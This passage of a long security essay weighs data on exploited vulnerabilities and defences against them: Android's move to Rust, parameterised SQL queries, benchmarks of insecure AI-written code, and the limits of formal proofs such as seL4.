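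CISA reached a similar conclusion about its whole catalogue in August 2026. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports CISA's finding that 41.5% of the entries belonged to what MITRE calls "stubborn weaknesses", which have been in the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. According to CISA, as summarised in gHale's *Tips to Address Software Vulnerabilities* (2026), most of the activity came from opportunistic criminals scanning the internet for exposed flaws, not from organised groups with zero-days.

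Zero-days are a better place to look for new attacks, because victims could not have stopped them by patching. Google counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a patch was public. Charrier and colleagues tracked 90 zero-days in 2025, after 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. About 35% were memory-safety defects, mainly use after free and out-of-bounds writes. Attackers also got into business equipment through SQL and command injection.

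Twenty-one of the 90 were in security and networking products, where missing input checks and incomplete authorisation were common, so Dai's complaint about security software still largely applies.

Some zero-days are variants, which are so similar to a specific flaw already reported that a more thorough fix for that flaw might have removed both. Charrier and colleagues don't count variants, but the Google researcher Maddie Stone found in *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* that 17 of 41 zero-days from 2022 were variants. An attacker who studies last year's patches can therefore find a zero-day without having a new idea. Two of the 2025 zero-days were in image-reading software, and attackers needed the same conditions to exploit them as to exploit a third flaw, which Google examined in a Samsung image library.

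### What the figures leave out

The catalogues differ greatly in size. The security firm VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had exploited 884 vulnerabilities in 2025, while CISA added 245 to its list (Gale, 2026, *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security*). For the first half of 2026, *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495, while Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts 239. Counts of CISA's additions in that half-year also differ, with KBY's monthly figures adding up to 146 and Flashpoint giving 82. KBY's figure is probably the better one, since its 75 for the second quarter matches the count in AhnLab's *Vulnerability Trend Report for Q2 2026*.

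Part of the variation comes from who looks for flaws and where they look. A third of VulnCheck's 495 flaws were in content management systems, the programs that run websites, and many of those were in WordPress plugins. Garrity links a sharp rise in exploited flaws since 2024 to three companies that began giving catalogue numbers to many more WordPress flaws. Attackers may have been breaking into the plugins at the same rate all along.

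VulnCheck also runs decoy machines with real vulnerabilities, and these allow a rough estimate of what the lists miss. In the first half of 2026 attackers used 61 different flaws against the decoys, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. If CISA lists the same fraction of all exploited flaws, its 146 additions suggest a total of

146 × 61/12 ≈ 740,

which is half as many again as VulnCheck knew about. The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. If decoys attract mass attacks on products that matter little to CISA, 740 is too high. If spies use a flaw against five embassies and nobody else, neither list is likely to include it, and comparing lists can't tell us how many such flaws there are.

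A zero-day can also look like an old mistake if the early attacks are discovered late. Garrity reports evidence that 23.43% of the 495 flaws were exploited on or before the day they were published. Some of the other 77%, which look like failures to patch, may also have been zero-days, because the dates are those of the earliest *known* exploitation. An attacker may have used a flaw undetected for a year before its publication, while the first recorded attack came from a criminal who read about it afterwards.

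New kinds of attack should be harder still to notice. Suppose investigators detect a fraction a of break-ins that use old mistakes and a fraction b of those that use new attacks. If new attacks make up a share s of detected break-ins, their true share is

(s/b) / (s/b + (1 − s)/a).

Suppose new attacks make up 2% of the break-ins that investigators detect, and investigators detect 80% of the break-ins that exploit old mistakes. If they also detect 80% of the break-ins that use new attacks, the true share of new attacks is 2%. If they detect only 5% of them, the true share is about 25%. For new attacks to be the majority, the detection rate for old mistakes would have to be more than 49 times the rate for new attacks. These numbers are invented to illustrate how large the difference in detection must be to reverse the usual conclusion.

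A difference that large is implausible for ordinary crime, because victims find the ransom note however the intruder got in. Investigators can then work backwards to the cause, though they may settle for the first familiar flaw they find. The difference is quite plausible for espionage, where the intruder hopes never to be discovered. Routers and security appliances usually can't run the software that companies use to spot intruders, and Charrier and colleagues think the 14 zero-days they found in equipment at the edge of networks understate the real number. They also suspect an undercount for browsers, which accounted for less than 10% of zero-days in 2025. They think better defences are working, but also that attackers have become better at hiding.

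The most capable attackers are therefore under-represented, but some do appear. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to commercial spyware companies than to traditional state espionage groups. Both have the money to develop new kinds of attack, yet the exploits Google caught still relied heavily on missing checks and on programs using memory they had already released. This is some evidence against Newstrom, because these attackers would presumably use cleverer methods if they needed them. But investigators may be catching the exploits that resemble earlier ones and missing the rest.

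Another problem is that a list counts each flaw once, however many people it hurts, so a flaw used against one journalist counts as much as one used against 10,000 companies. This can exaggerate the importance of zero-days, since spies choose their targets carefully, but it can also understate it. In 2025 an extortion group exploited Oracle's business software weeks before a patch existed and then sent threatening emails to executives at many organisations. The whole campaign added only one or two entries to Google's count.

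### Seven cases from Google's review

Charrier and colleagues describe some flaws in enough detail to sort them into new attacks, subtle instances and basic defects. Five of the seven flaws below let an attacker who has taken over a web page's process escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier between that process and the rest of the machine.

| Target | What went wrong | Class |
|---|---|---|
| SonicWall remote-access appliance | An internal service ran files without checking their signatures | Basic defect |
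| Samsung image library | A malformed picture caused writing outside a buffer | Basic defect |
| Browser graphics on Apple devices | A component passed on the wrong size for a buffer | Basic defect, probably |
| Chrome on Windows | Chrome failed to reject a special value, −2, in a message between its own processes | Subtle instance |
| Android phones with Qualcomm graphics | A particular series of drawing commands led to use after free | Subtle instance |
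| Android phones with Mali graphics | Changing a buffer during an unfinished operation led to writing outside it | Subtle instance |
| Android's system for running apps | Rebuilding an object of a type that should never exist led to use after free | Subtle instance, possibly new |

Google calls the Samsung flaw "quite shallow" and has not confirmed that attackers used it before the patch. The last case comes closest to a new attack, but the argument for calling it new is fairly weak. Charrier and colleagues think that this class of vulnerability and the route to it may be new to the public, but they had already seen attackers take the same route with other flaws, and the result was an ordinary memory error.

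This sorting gives three basic defects, four subtle instances and no clear new attack. Other reasonable definitions give different totals, so people who agree on every fact in the table may still disagree about whether break-ins use old mistakes. If a defect is basic whenever a documented remedy would have stopped it, all seven are basic, because either an input check or a memory-safe language would have been enough. Under the NCSC's method, even Chrome's failure to reject −2 would be unforgivable, since checking input counts as easy. If an attack is new whenever its route was not public, there is at least one new attack.

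The sample also leans towards difficult flaws. Google picked these cases because they were technically interesting, and browser sandboxes are among the best-defended targets. Including the injection flaws in business appliances, which Charrier and colleagues call "rudimentary avenues for initial access", would add to the count of basic defects. Charrier and colleagues also mention logic and design flaws, where the software works as intended but the design is insecure. They don't say how many there were, but new attacks are most likely to be in that group, as Cohen's virus would be.

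Larger collections have the same problem with definitions. Each row below is a defensible measure of how much exploitation relies on old mistakes.

| What counts as an old mistake | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| The first known exploitation came after the flaw was published | 77% | VulnCheck's 495 flaws, first half of 2026 |
| The kind of defect has been in MITRE's Top 25 nearly every year since 2019 | 41.5% | CISA's catalogue |
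| The flaw is a memory-safety defect | About 35% | Google's 90 zero-days of 2025 |

Most of the other 58.5% of CISA's entries are presumably of known kinds that are less common or that moved in and out of the Top 25, rather than new attacks.

Nearly every flaw would count as old if it only had to fit some known kind, partly because of how people classify flaws. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) lists 956 kinds of weakness as of October, 16 of them added that month. Someone reporting a strange new flaw has to choose from this list, and can always use a broad heading such as "improper input validation". That heading has 113 entries in CISA's catalogue, more than any other, according to UZCERT, Uzbekistan's computer emergency team. MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* shows that MITRE relied on other people's classifications of the exploited flaws and did not check each one independently.

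### Would attackers switch to new attacks?

Even if records of break-ins were perfect, Newstrom could reply that attackers may use old mistakes only because those mistakes still work. If programmers eliminated them, he could say, attackers would invent new attacks. Burglars who find the front door open don't pick the lock, so counting open doors is a poor way to estimate how many burglars can pick locks.

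This argument is partly right, because the data describe what attackers do while basic defects are plentiful. We can't infer from them that removing the defects behind 77% of exploited flaws would prevent 77% of break-ins. Some attackers would find another way in, and a spy agency with one target and a large budget almost certainly would.

But the reply works only if the alternative is a new attack, and attackers have usually had easier options. Browsers offer a small test, because their makers have spent years strengthening the sandboxes. None of the sandbox escapes that Google analysed in 2025 relied on a general flaw in the sandbox. Attackers did switch, as the objection predicts, but largely to familiar kinds of defect in the less carefully defended operating system or graphics software underneath. Operating systems' share of zero-days rose from 33% in 2023 to 40% in 2024 and 44% in 2025.

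Some attackers strung together three or more vulnerabilities to take over a phone. Others settled for less access, such as those who needed only the Samsung image flaw to reach a phone's photos and videos. Both groups could still attack, but they had to do more work or accept a smaller gain than before.

Criminals who look for easy profit have less room to adapt, since a more expensive exploit can turn their profit into a loss, as in the online bank example. Government agencies made this point in advice about the flaws attackers exploited most in 2022. HSToday quotes them as expecting that prompt patching could slow attackers down and push them towards methods that take more time and money. The agencies had no measurement of how many attackers would give up.

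The browser evidence is limited because attackers could still move to weaker code. Nobody has removed basic defects from everything at once, so nobody knows how many attackers would then invent new methods, or how quickly they would succeed.

### Data that would settle the point

To find out how real break-ins happen, investigators would need to search a random sample of organisations thoroughly for intruders, including organisations that have noticed nothing wrong. Better lists of vulnerabilities would not be enough. People who didn't know the attacker's identity would then decide whether each break-in used a new, subtle or basic method, following rules fixed in advance. Christey's five tests would be a reasonable start for these rules. The results should include the cases where nobody could work out the cause, since leaving them out would favour familiar explanations.

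To find out how many new attacks investigators miss, some organisations could keep complete records of their network traffic and copies of their machines for ten years. Whenever somebody described a new kind of attack, researchers could search the records for it. If they regularly found that attackers had been using such methods for years, Newstrom's worry would deserve much more weight than it does on current figures. An attack like Spectre might leave too little trace to find even in these records.

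Testing whether attackers switch to other methods when one kind of defect is removed requires a comparison over time. Suppose a company removes that defect from one product but not yet from a similar one. Researchers could then track successful break-ins among the users of both products and what the attackers did instead. If break-ins fell and stayed low for the fixed product, that would support Dai's emphasis on basic defects. If they soon returned to the old level through methods nobody had described, that would support Newstrom. If they returned through another well-known kind of defect, programmers would have to remove that one too before researchers could tell which view the evidence supported.

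## Whether known kinds of defect can be eliminated

If familiar mistakes account for most recorded break-ins, eliminating a whole kind of mistake should help. Programmers can change their tools so that the mistake no longer creates a vulnerability, rather than repairing each instance. Memory-safe languages do this for buffer overflows, and Google's Android phone system is an unusually well-documented case of a large project adopting one.

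### How a memory-safe language stops an overflow

Rust is a memory-safe language that can replace C in operating systems. Rust stores the length of each buffer, and the compiler, which translates source code into machine code, adds a check before each access that the position is within that length. In the toy login program, the name occupies positions 0 to 7, so when the loop reaches position 8, the check fails, the program stops, and the administrator flag keeps its old value.

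Programmers don't have to remember this check, so the earlier estimate of ten forgotten checks in 10,000 no longer applies. The check would also have made the OpenSSH flaw of 2002 much less harmful. The multiplication might still have given 4 instead of 2³² + 4, but the program would have stopped when it tried to store a second answer. An attacker can still crash such a program, which is a nuisance on a server, but doesn't get control of the machine.

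Bounds checks don't prevent use after free, where a program goes on using memory it has released. Rust deals with that through ownership rules, which the compiler enforces before the program ever runs. Each piece of data has exactly one owner, and the program releases the data when the owner goes out of use. Other code may borrow the data by holding a reference to it, but a reference may not outlast the owner, and nobody may change the data while someone else's reference to it is still in use. The compiler rejects this program:

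```
let mut scores = vec![70, 85];
let first = &scores[0];
scores.push(90);
println!("{}", first);
```

The second line borrows the first score. The third adds a score to the list. If the list has no spare room, the program has to copy it to a larger area of memory and release the old one, which would leave `first` pointing to released memory. The equivalent C++ program compiles and often appears to work.

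Java, which appeared in 1995, also prevents both errors, but it uses a background process to find free memory, and operating system developers mostly rejected the overhead. The first stable version of Rust came out in 2015. In 2002, OpenSSH's developers could have chosen a safe language, but no widely used one offered C's speed and control.

Some programs need exceptions to the memory-safety rules. A program that controls hardware has to write to particular addresses, and one that calls old C code has to rely on what it returns. Rust allows this inside blocks marked `unsafe`, where the programmer can use a memory address that the compiler has not checked. A mistake there can corrupt memory that the safe code relies on, so Rust's memory-safety guarantee holds only if every unsafe block is correct. AI has found a memory flaw even in a virtual machine monitor (a program that runs simulated computers)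 written in a memory-safe language. But reviewers can at least look for such mistakes in the marked blocks. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, estimates that about 4% of Android's Rust code is inside unsafe blocks, and adds that most of the usual checks still apply there.

### Android's figures

Google's Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. In November 2025, Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, reported that memory errors had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time.

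A share can fall simply because other vulnerabilities increase, so the counts matter too. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) reports 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities for 2019, and ThreatDown reports 85 for 2022. The number rose slightly in 2023. Google (2024) counted 27 by September 2024 and projected 36 for the whole year.

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all vulnerabilities | Implied number of others |
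|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | About 70 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected) | 24% | About 114 |
| 2025 | No count published with the share | Below 20% | Unknown |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. For example, 223 is 76% of about 293, which leaves 70 others. By these figures, memory errors fell by 84% in five years, but the total fell by only about half because the number of other vulnerabilities grew. Android also grew, and people may have searched harder, so its other code did not necessarily get worse. The 2025 share is weaker evidence, because it could have dropped below 20% without a further fall in memory errors, for example if they had stayed at 36 while the others rose to 145.

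Vander Stoep also compares the two languages line by line. Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability:

1 ÷ 5 million lines = 0.2 per million lines.

Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines, 5,000 times as high. Vander Stoep claims only that the reduction is more than a thousandfold.

One event is very little to estimate a rate from. If the true rate were 1.1 flaws per million lines and flaws turned up independently, Google would expect between five and six in 5 million lines, and would find at most one about 2.5% of the time. A much higher rate is hard to believe, but any rate up to 1.1 is possible, so chance alone could mean that the true ratio is about 900 rather than 5,000.

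The Rust code is also young, so people have had less time to find its flaws. In a simulation of a project like Android, Google assumed that a vulnerability lasts 2.5 years on average before somebody removes it. If flaws in Rust last as long and the average line of Rust is one year old, people will have found only 1 − e^(−1/2.5), or about a third, of them. Correcting for that lowers the ratio to about 300.

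The figure for C and C++ may also be too high. It amounts to one memory-safety vulnerability per thousand lines, which matches the highest of the NCSC's four estimates for defects of *every* kind, most of which are harmless. If Google's figure is ten times too high, the ratio falls to about 30. The languages weren't assigned at random either, so the team may have chosen easier jobs for Rust. Still, a thirtyfold reduction after several pessimistic corrections is very large for a change in how people write software.

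The same data suggest that code in unsafe blocks is less prone to vulnerabilities than Google's historical C and C++, contrary to a common worry. Four percent of the 5 million lines, or 200,000, are in unsafe blocks. If those lines had as many vulnerabilities per line as the historical C and C++, they should contain about 200, but Google had found one. Even if two thirds were still hidden, it should have found more than 60.

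### The near miss

That one vulnerability was in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that reads pictures in the AVIF format. It was a buffer overflow in unsafe code, one of the few places where Rust leaves bounds checks to the programmer. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-48530* (2025), an entry from Croatia's computer emergency team, attributes the flaw to an incorrect bounds check and says that an attacker who combined it with others might run code remotely on a victim's phone.

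Android's memory allocator, Scudo, made the flaw unexploitable. An allocator gives programs memory on request. Scudo surrounds large allocations with guard pages, which are addresses the program may not touch. The CrabbyAVIF overflow ran straight past the end of its buffer, so it was bound to hit the guard page and crash. The crash also helped Google find the flaw, but the crash reports didn't clearly show that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the engineers down.

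According to Vander Stoep, Google fixed the flaw before any public release contained it. Yet the Android security bulletin for August 2025 rated it critical, and SecurityWeek, after discussing other flaws, described it as the most severe of the remaining five. The likely reason for the rating is that some phone makers don't use Scudo. Google is trying to make Scudo compulsory. Until then, it plans to rate flaws that Scudo would stop high enough for phone makers to take them seriously. MITRE's *CVE-2025-48530* (2025) lists no known exploitation.

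The episode is a fair example of Sandberg's layers. Rust and Scudo work in different ways, so a programmer's mistake in an unsafe block did not weaken the guard page. Scudo might not have stopped an overflow that jumped over the guard page, or one from a small allocation without a guard page.

### Why old code slows the gain

Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024, so the fall in memory errors needs explaining. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities are concentrated in new and recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in old code. If L is the average lifetime of a vulnerability, the fraction that remains after t years is

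e^(−t/L).

If vulnerabilities have an average lifetime (L) of 2.5 years, 13.5% of the original ones remain after five years, which makes five-year-old code 7.4 times less vulnerable than new code. A study of other open-source projects implies a slower decline, with five-year-old code 3.4 times less vulnerable than new code. At those two rates, a team that stopped adding memory errors today would still have 2% to 9% of its current ones in ten years.

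This makes it much less urgent to rewrite everything. Google simulated a project that doubles in size every six years and gradually moves new code to a memory-safe language over ten years. In the final year, the amount of memory-unsafe code is still growing, but the number of memory errors has dropped sharply. Google suspects that Android's results came partly from its work to improve the old code, as well as from the switch to Rust.

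Leaving most old code alone avoids much of the conversion work that led the NCSC to rate changing languages as hard. New code also seems to take less work to produce in Rust. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review, and that the team had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Many of the engineers write both languages, but those who like Rust may have chosen to use it more.

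One weakness of the model is that its lifetimes come only from vulnerabilities that people have found. The decline also depends on people continuing to search, since flaws in old code don't disappear by themselves. Better tools may find many more of them, as Aisle's analyser did in OpenSSL. A team can speed up the decline by rewriting only the code that strangers can reach. Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, has replaced its readers for PNG pictures, web fonts and JSON, a common data format, with Rust versions.

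The remaining C and C++ code gives attackers plenty of flaws to exploit. For example, Google's seven detailed cases from 2025 included four Android flaws, all of them memory errors. An 84% fall in the number of flaws therefore need not reduce the number of phones that spies can break into by the same proportion.

### SQL injection has a cure that people don't have to use

SQL injection has had a reliable remedy for more than twenty years. Instead of inserting a visitor's text into a database request, the program first sends the request with a gap in it:

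```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?
```

In a parameterised query, the database works out the structure of the request before it receives the visitor's text. The program then supplies that text separately, and the database uses it only as a value to compare with. If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the database looks for a user with that name and finds nobody.

CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) notes that MySQL, a popular database, has offered the technique since 2004. The agencies prefer it to removing dangerous characters from the visitor's text, because attackers can often get around the removal. Yet SQL injection rose from third to second place in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). GCVE's *CWE-89*, a public index, lists 29,732 records of it, and new ones were still being added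 in October 2026.

The main reason is probably that the dangerous method still works. A database request is ordinary text, and most programming languages let programmers build text by joining pieces together. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, lists a critical flaw in FacturaScripts, a business program that joined users' text directly into its database requests until release 2025.81. Someone also has to convert old requests by hand. *Spinner* (2021), which proposes a rival defence against injection, checked 866 requests in the programs it studied and found that none used the safe form.

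The technique also doesn't work for every part of a request. A parameter can stand for a value, such as a name, but not for a keyword. *Spinner* gives the example of DESC, which sorts results in descending order. A programmer who lets visitors choose the order has to build that part of the request some other way, preferably by picking from a fixed list.

A project that uses a shared library for all its database requests is still vulnerable if the library has a flaw. In May 2026 attackers exploited an SQL injection flaw in Drupal, a program that runs many websites. VPNCentral's *CISA Adds Drupal Core SQL Injection Vulnerability to KEV After Active Exploitation* reports that anonymous visitors could trigger it on sites that used the PostgreSQL database. HEAL Security places the flaw in Drupal's database abstraction layer, the shared code that handles its database requests. Because so many sites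 used this code, one mistake exposed them, but a single repair could also fix them all.

Rust makes memory-safe code the default and requires programmers to label the exceptions, whereas most database libraries offer parameterised queries as one option among several. CISA's *Product Security Bad Practices* tells manufacturers to enforce parameterised queries throughout a product, or to use a library that generates them automatically. A company could also have its tools reject any query whose text isn't fixed in the code. SQL injection could then become as rare in the company's new code as buffer overflows are in Android's Rust code.

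### Does it help to change the author?

In 2002, Dai asked what people's inability to write secure software meant for the future, and Leitl answered, "making computers grow their own code. Isn't it obvious?" Computers now write a great deal of code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google puts the AI-generated share of its new code at 75%.

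AI models learned to program largely from human code, and they make many of the same mistakes. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched public GitHub projects for files whose comments credited an AI tool, and found defects including SQL injection. According to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), they examined 7,703 files and found at least one detectable flaw in 12.1% of them. Programmers may have corrected some of these files before publishing them, and automatic checks miss many flaws.

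Rates are much higher when researchers choose risky tasks. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested seven models and found vulnerabilities in 67% of answers about reserving memory, 87% of those about integer arithmetic and 56% of those about handling input. All seven produced code like this:

```
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

`malloc` reserves memory in C, so this is nearly the same as the OpenSSH mistake of 2002. On a 64-bit machine, the result wraps around only when n is far larger, so the line is often harmless today. But the models still left out the check that makes it safe on any machine.

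Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models a harder test in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the surrounding code and asked AI agents to write it again from a description that didn't mention security. They did this at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the program, for a total of 450 tasks. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether the original attack still succeeded. Depending on the model, 74% to 91% of the programs worked. The best model, Claude Fable 5, produced working, secure code in only 25.1% of tasks. Across all six models, the figure was 34.3% for memory safety and 19.4% for SQL injection, though only eight of the 150 vulnerabilities were SQL injections.

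These scores don't show that AI writes worse code than people do. Every task is set where human programmers had left a vulnerability, so the original programmers would score zero. Wu and colleagues also favoured vulnerabilities that were in large programs and took many changed lines to fix. A fair comparison needs ordinary tasks that both people and models attempt. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) comes closer to this by running the same scanner on human and AI code. It found the widest security gap between the two in Java. For one kind of flaw, debugging code left active, the scanner raised 17,533 alarms about one AI model's code and 1,948 about the human code.

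In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the secure and insecure code differed only slightly. The agents had to write a service that connects a storage device by running a system command. Four models, including Claude Fable 5, gave the device's details to the command as separate items. The other two joined everything into one line of text and sent it to the system's command interpreter, so an attacker could add their own commands. All six versions passed the same functional tests.

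The models often failed to use what they had learned about security. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained 16 to 17 percentage points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. For most of these models, as for OpenSSH's developers, part of the problem is neglect, which a company can easily fix by adding the sentence to every request. Even with that sentence, most of the tasks still ended in insecure or broken code.

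Insecure existing code makes the problem worse. Sun and colleagues gave AI agents 20 programming tasks in real C and C++ projects, each in two versions. In one version, similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety checks, and in the other it did not. The share of secure answers was 35.4 percentage points lower on average in the version without the checks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. Telling them to be careful with existing code made them copy its flaws less often, but didn't stop them entirely.

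Google's model of decline assumes that a team can stop adding flaws while the number of old ones falls. That assumption fails if an agent copies old flaws into new C code. If the new code is in safe Rust, however, the compiler adds the length checks that the agent leaves out. Leitl's suggestion therefore works much better combined with a change of language than alone.

### What is left when a kind of defect is gone

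Memory safety prevents only one class of mistakes. About 114 of Android's vulnerabilities in 2024 were of other kinds, and a program in a memory-safe language can still show one customer's bank statement to another. But Google considers memory errors more severe than most others and more useful to attackers, so eliminating them improves security more than their share of the total suggests.

Wu and colleagues' models did worst on rules that the description left unstated. Their code both worked and was secure in 18.3% of attempts where the danger was poor access control, and in 0.7% where the danger was revealing information that the program should have withheld. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) attributes only 9.6% of AI-introduced vulnerabilities in real projects to access control and permissions, and most of the rest to unsafe functions and badly handled input. This is consistent with Wu and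 colleagues' results if programmers rarely let AI decide who may see what. The access-control share could grow as they hand over more of that work.

Language designers can provide bounds checks for every program because a bounds check always means the same thing, but they can't do this for access rules, because who may read a document depends on what its owner wants. Missing authorisation, where a program never checks whether a user is allowed to do something, rose from ninth to fourth place in MITRE's 2025 list. A web framework can guard against this by refusing every request for which the programmer hasn't written a rule, so that a forgotten rule locks people out and somebody complains. But if the programmer writes a rule that lets in the wrong people, the framework will enforce it, and those people may have no reason to complain.

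## What a proof of security rules out

A web framework enforces an access rule by checking each request as it arrives. A proof can show in advance that a program will never break a rule, whatever requests it receives. Such proofs are the strongest challenge to Newstrom's slogan that "you can't prove a negative", because engineers have proved broad claims about what working software will never do. The best-known example is seL4, the small operating-system kernel that Spectre compromised.

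### The theorem about seL4

A kernel controls which programs may use which parts of memory, so an attacker who takes over the kernel controls the whole machine. seL4 is a microkernel, so it does only this job and a few others, and leaves files, networking and the rest to ordinary programs. Böhme reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof.

The proof connects two descriptions of the kernel. One is an abstract specification, which defines the result of every request that a program can make. For example, if a program asks to write to memory it has no right to use, it should get an error and nothing else should change. The other description is the C code. Let A be the set of behaviours that the specification allows, and C the set of behaviours that the code can produce. The main theorem is

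C ⊆ A.

In words, the code never does anything that the specification forbids. The developers then proved that the specification guarantees integrity, meaning that no program can change data it has no permission to write. Because C ⊆ A, the code guarantees integrity too.

The integrity theorem covers every possible sequence of requests to the kernel, including those that attackers have not yet invented. Neither theorem contains a list of attacks. The integrity theorem comes close to what Newstrom thought so hard to prove, at least for one program and one kind of harm.

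The main theorem also rules out buffer overflows, though it doesn't mention them. The C standard sets no requirements for what a program does after it writes outside a buffer, so the program might then do something outside A. To prove C ⊆ A, the developers had to show that the kernel never writes outside a buffer. The seL4 project says its proofs also exclude other errors, including null pointer dereferences (attempts to use an empty address), memory leaks and arithmetic exceptions.

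Confidentiality needs a different kind of theorem. Suppose the specification lets the kernel answer some request with either 0 or 1. A kernel that always answers with one bit of somebody's password satisfies that specification but leaks the bit. A confidentiality theorem therefore compares two runs of the machine that start out identical except for one program's secret data. If another program has no right to that data, everything it can observe must be the same in both runs.

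### What the proof takes for granted

*What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the seL4 proof. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly language, which programmers write directly for the processor, are correct in the ARM version, as are another 1,200 lines that start the kernel. People check these lines by hand. The proof also assumes that the processor works as the model describes and that nobody has tampered with it.

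Some devices, such as many network cards, can write directly to memory, bypassing the processor's protections. A faulty driver (the program that operates a device) could make the card overwrite the kernel, even if the kernel's own code followed its specification. Anyone who wants the guarantee on a machine with such devices also has to verify the devices' drivers.

One part of the proof concerns the kernel's own use of memory, and the developers had to work out for themselves which conditions to prove there. The proof checker can't detect a missing condition, and the developers write that "you have to trust us" on this point.

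The list of assumptions has become shorter. *seL4*, the paper that reported the original proof, assumed that the compiler was correct. For some processors, automatic tools now check that the compiled kernel matches its C code. The developers also proved that an earlier version of the start-up code was correct. But they think some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, if only because a cosmic ray can change a bit in memory.

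Spectre got past seL4 because the proof assumes that its model of the machine includes every channel by which information can flow. The developers write, "We know this not to be the case." The model omits how long it takes to read from memory. In a Spectre attack, the attacker's program may find the same values in its own memory in both runs, but one read is faster in one run than in the other. This timing difference leaks the secret, even though the confidentiality theorem is still true.

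The integrity theorem doesn't depend on this assumption. Timing alone can therefore let an attacker read secrets on seL4, but not change the kernel's data. But an attacker who reads an administrator's password can then log in and make any change the administrator is allowed to make.

### The modelling gap, layer by layer

The modelling gap is Böhme's term for the difference between the system in the proof and the system that actually runs. It can occur at several levels, and attackers or researchers have exploited it at each one.

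The specification itself may leave out a property that users need. Böhme's example is Nakamoto consensus, the procedure by which Bitcoin's computers agree on a list of payments. Researchers proved it safe and live, meaning roughly that the computers agree about confirmed payments and that new payments keep getting confirmed. But an attacker may be able to cut the network in two. Each half then keeps confirming payments, and when the halves reconnect, the computers keep one list and discard the other, so a merchant can lose a payment that looked final. To prevent this, a protocol needs a further property called finality.

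A good specification doesn't help if the source code fails to follow it. SHA-3 is a carefully analysed standard method for computing a short fingerprint of a file, designed so that nobody can construct another with the same fingerprint. Böhme describes it as the method people currently consider most secure. Yet the most widely used program for computing it had a simple buffer overflow, the kind of mistake Dai complained about in 2002. The bug let attackers construct files with matching fingerprints and even run their own code on a victim's machine.

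The compiler can also remove a precaution that was present in the source code. A careful programmer might erase a password from memory just before a function ends:

```
memset(password, 0, sizeof(password));
return;
```

If no later instruction reads those zeros, the compiler may delete the first line to save time. Even a compiler proved correct may do this, because the program gives the same results either way. The password then stays in memory, where another flaw can expose it. D'Silva and colleagues, whose work Böhme cites, identified several compiler optimisations that preserve a program's results but weaken its security.

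Ken Thompson, who had described the Unix login leak with Morris, explained in a lecture how someone could do such damage on purpose. A rigged compiler would insert a vulnerability into certain programs and insert the rigging into any new compiler it compiled. The attacker could then delete the rigging from the compiler's source code, and nobody who read the source would find anything wrong. Checking the compiled program directly, as seL4's developers now do, would defeat this trick as long as the checking tools had not been rigged too.

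At the lowest level, the processor may not behave as documented. *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* describes a hypothetical verified program that runs a provably secure protocol on a processor with a flaw in its internal instructions. In 2023, a researcher found such a flaw, called Zenbleed, in AMD's Zen 2 processors. Anyone who could run a certain sequence of instructions could read data that other programs on the same chip were copying or comparing, even in other virtual machines. No proof about those programs could have prevented this, because the flaw was in the processor.

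Guarantees can also fail when parts of a system are combined. Mergendahl and colleagues studied programs written partly in C and partly in Rust. The C part had a protection that stops attackers from redirecting a program's execution, and the Rust part was memory-safe. The researchers used the C part to corrupt memory, then used the corrupted memory to redirect the Rust part, which didn't need that protection while its memory was intact. Anyone verifying a large system piece by piece therefore has to check that each piece provides what the others assume.

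### How nine assumptions broke two enclave designs

Bognar and colleagues looked for such gaps in two enclave designs for small embedded processors, both of which other researchers had proved secure. An enclave holds a program and its secrets in memory that no other software on the chip, including the operating system, should be able to read or change. Böhme writes that Bognar's team identified nine assumptions behind the proofs and showed how to attack the designs by violating each one.

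Some of these assumptions sound too minor to be worth checking. One was that all components use keys of the same length. Another was that an interrupted enclave can resume only where it stopped, and only once. A third was that the wires that carry memory addresses from other devices carry the whole address.

For example, suppose an enclave occupies addresses 1000 to 1015 and a guard circuit blocks any device that requests an address in this range. If the wires to the guard drop the last binary digit of each address, which halves the number, a request for address 1000 reaches the guard as 500. The guard lets it through, and the device reads the enclave's secrets. A proof that the guard blocks every address from 1000 to 1015 would be correct, but it would not rule out this attack.

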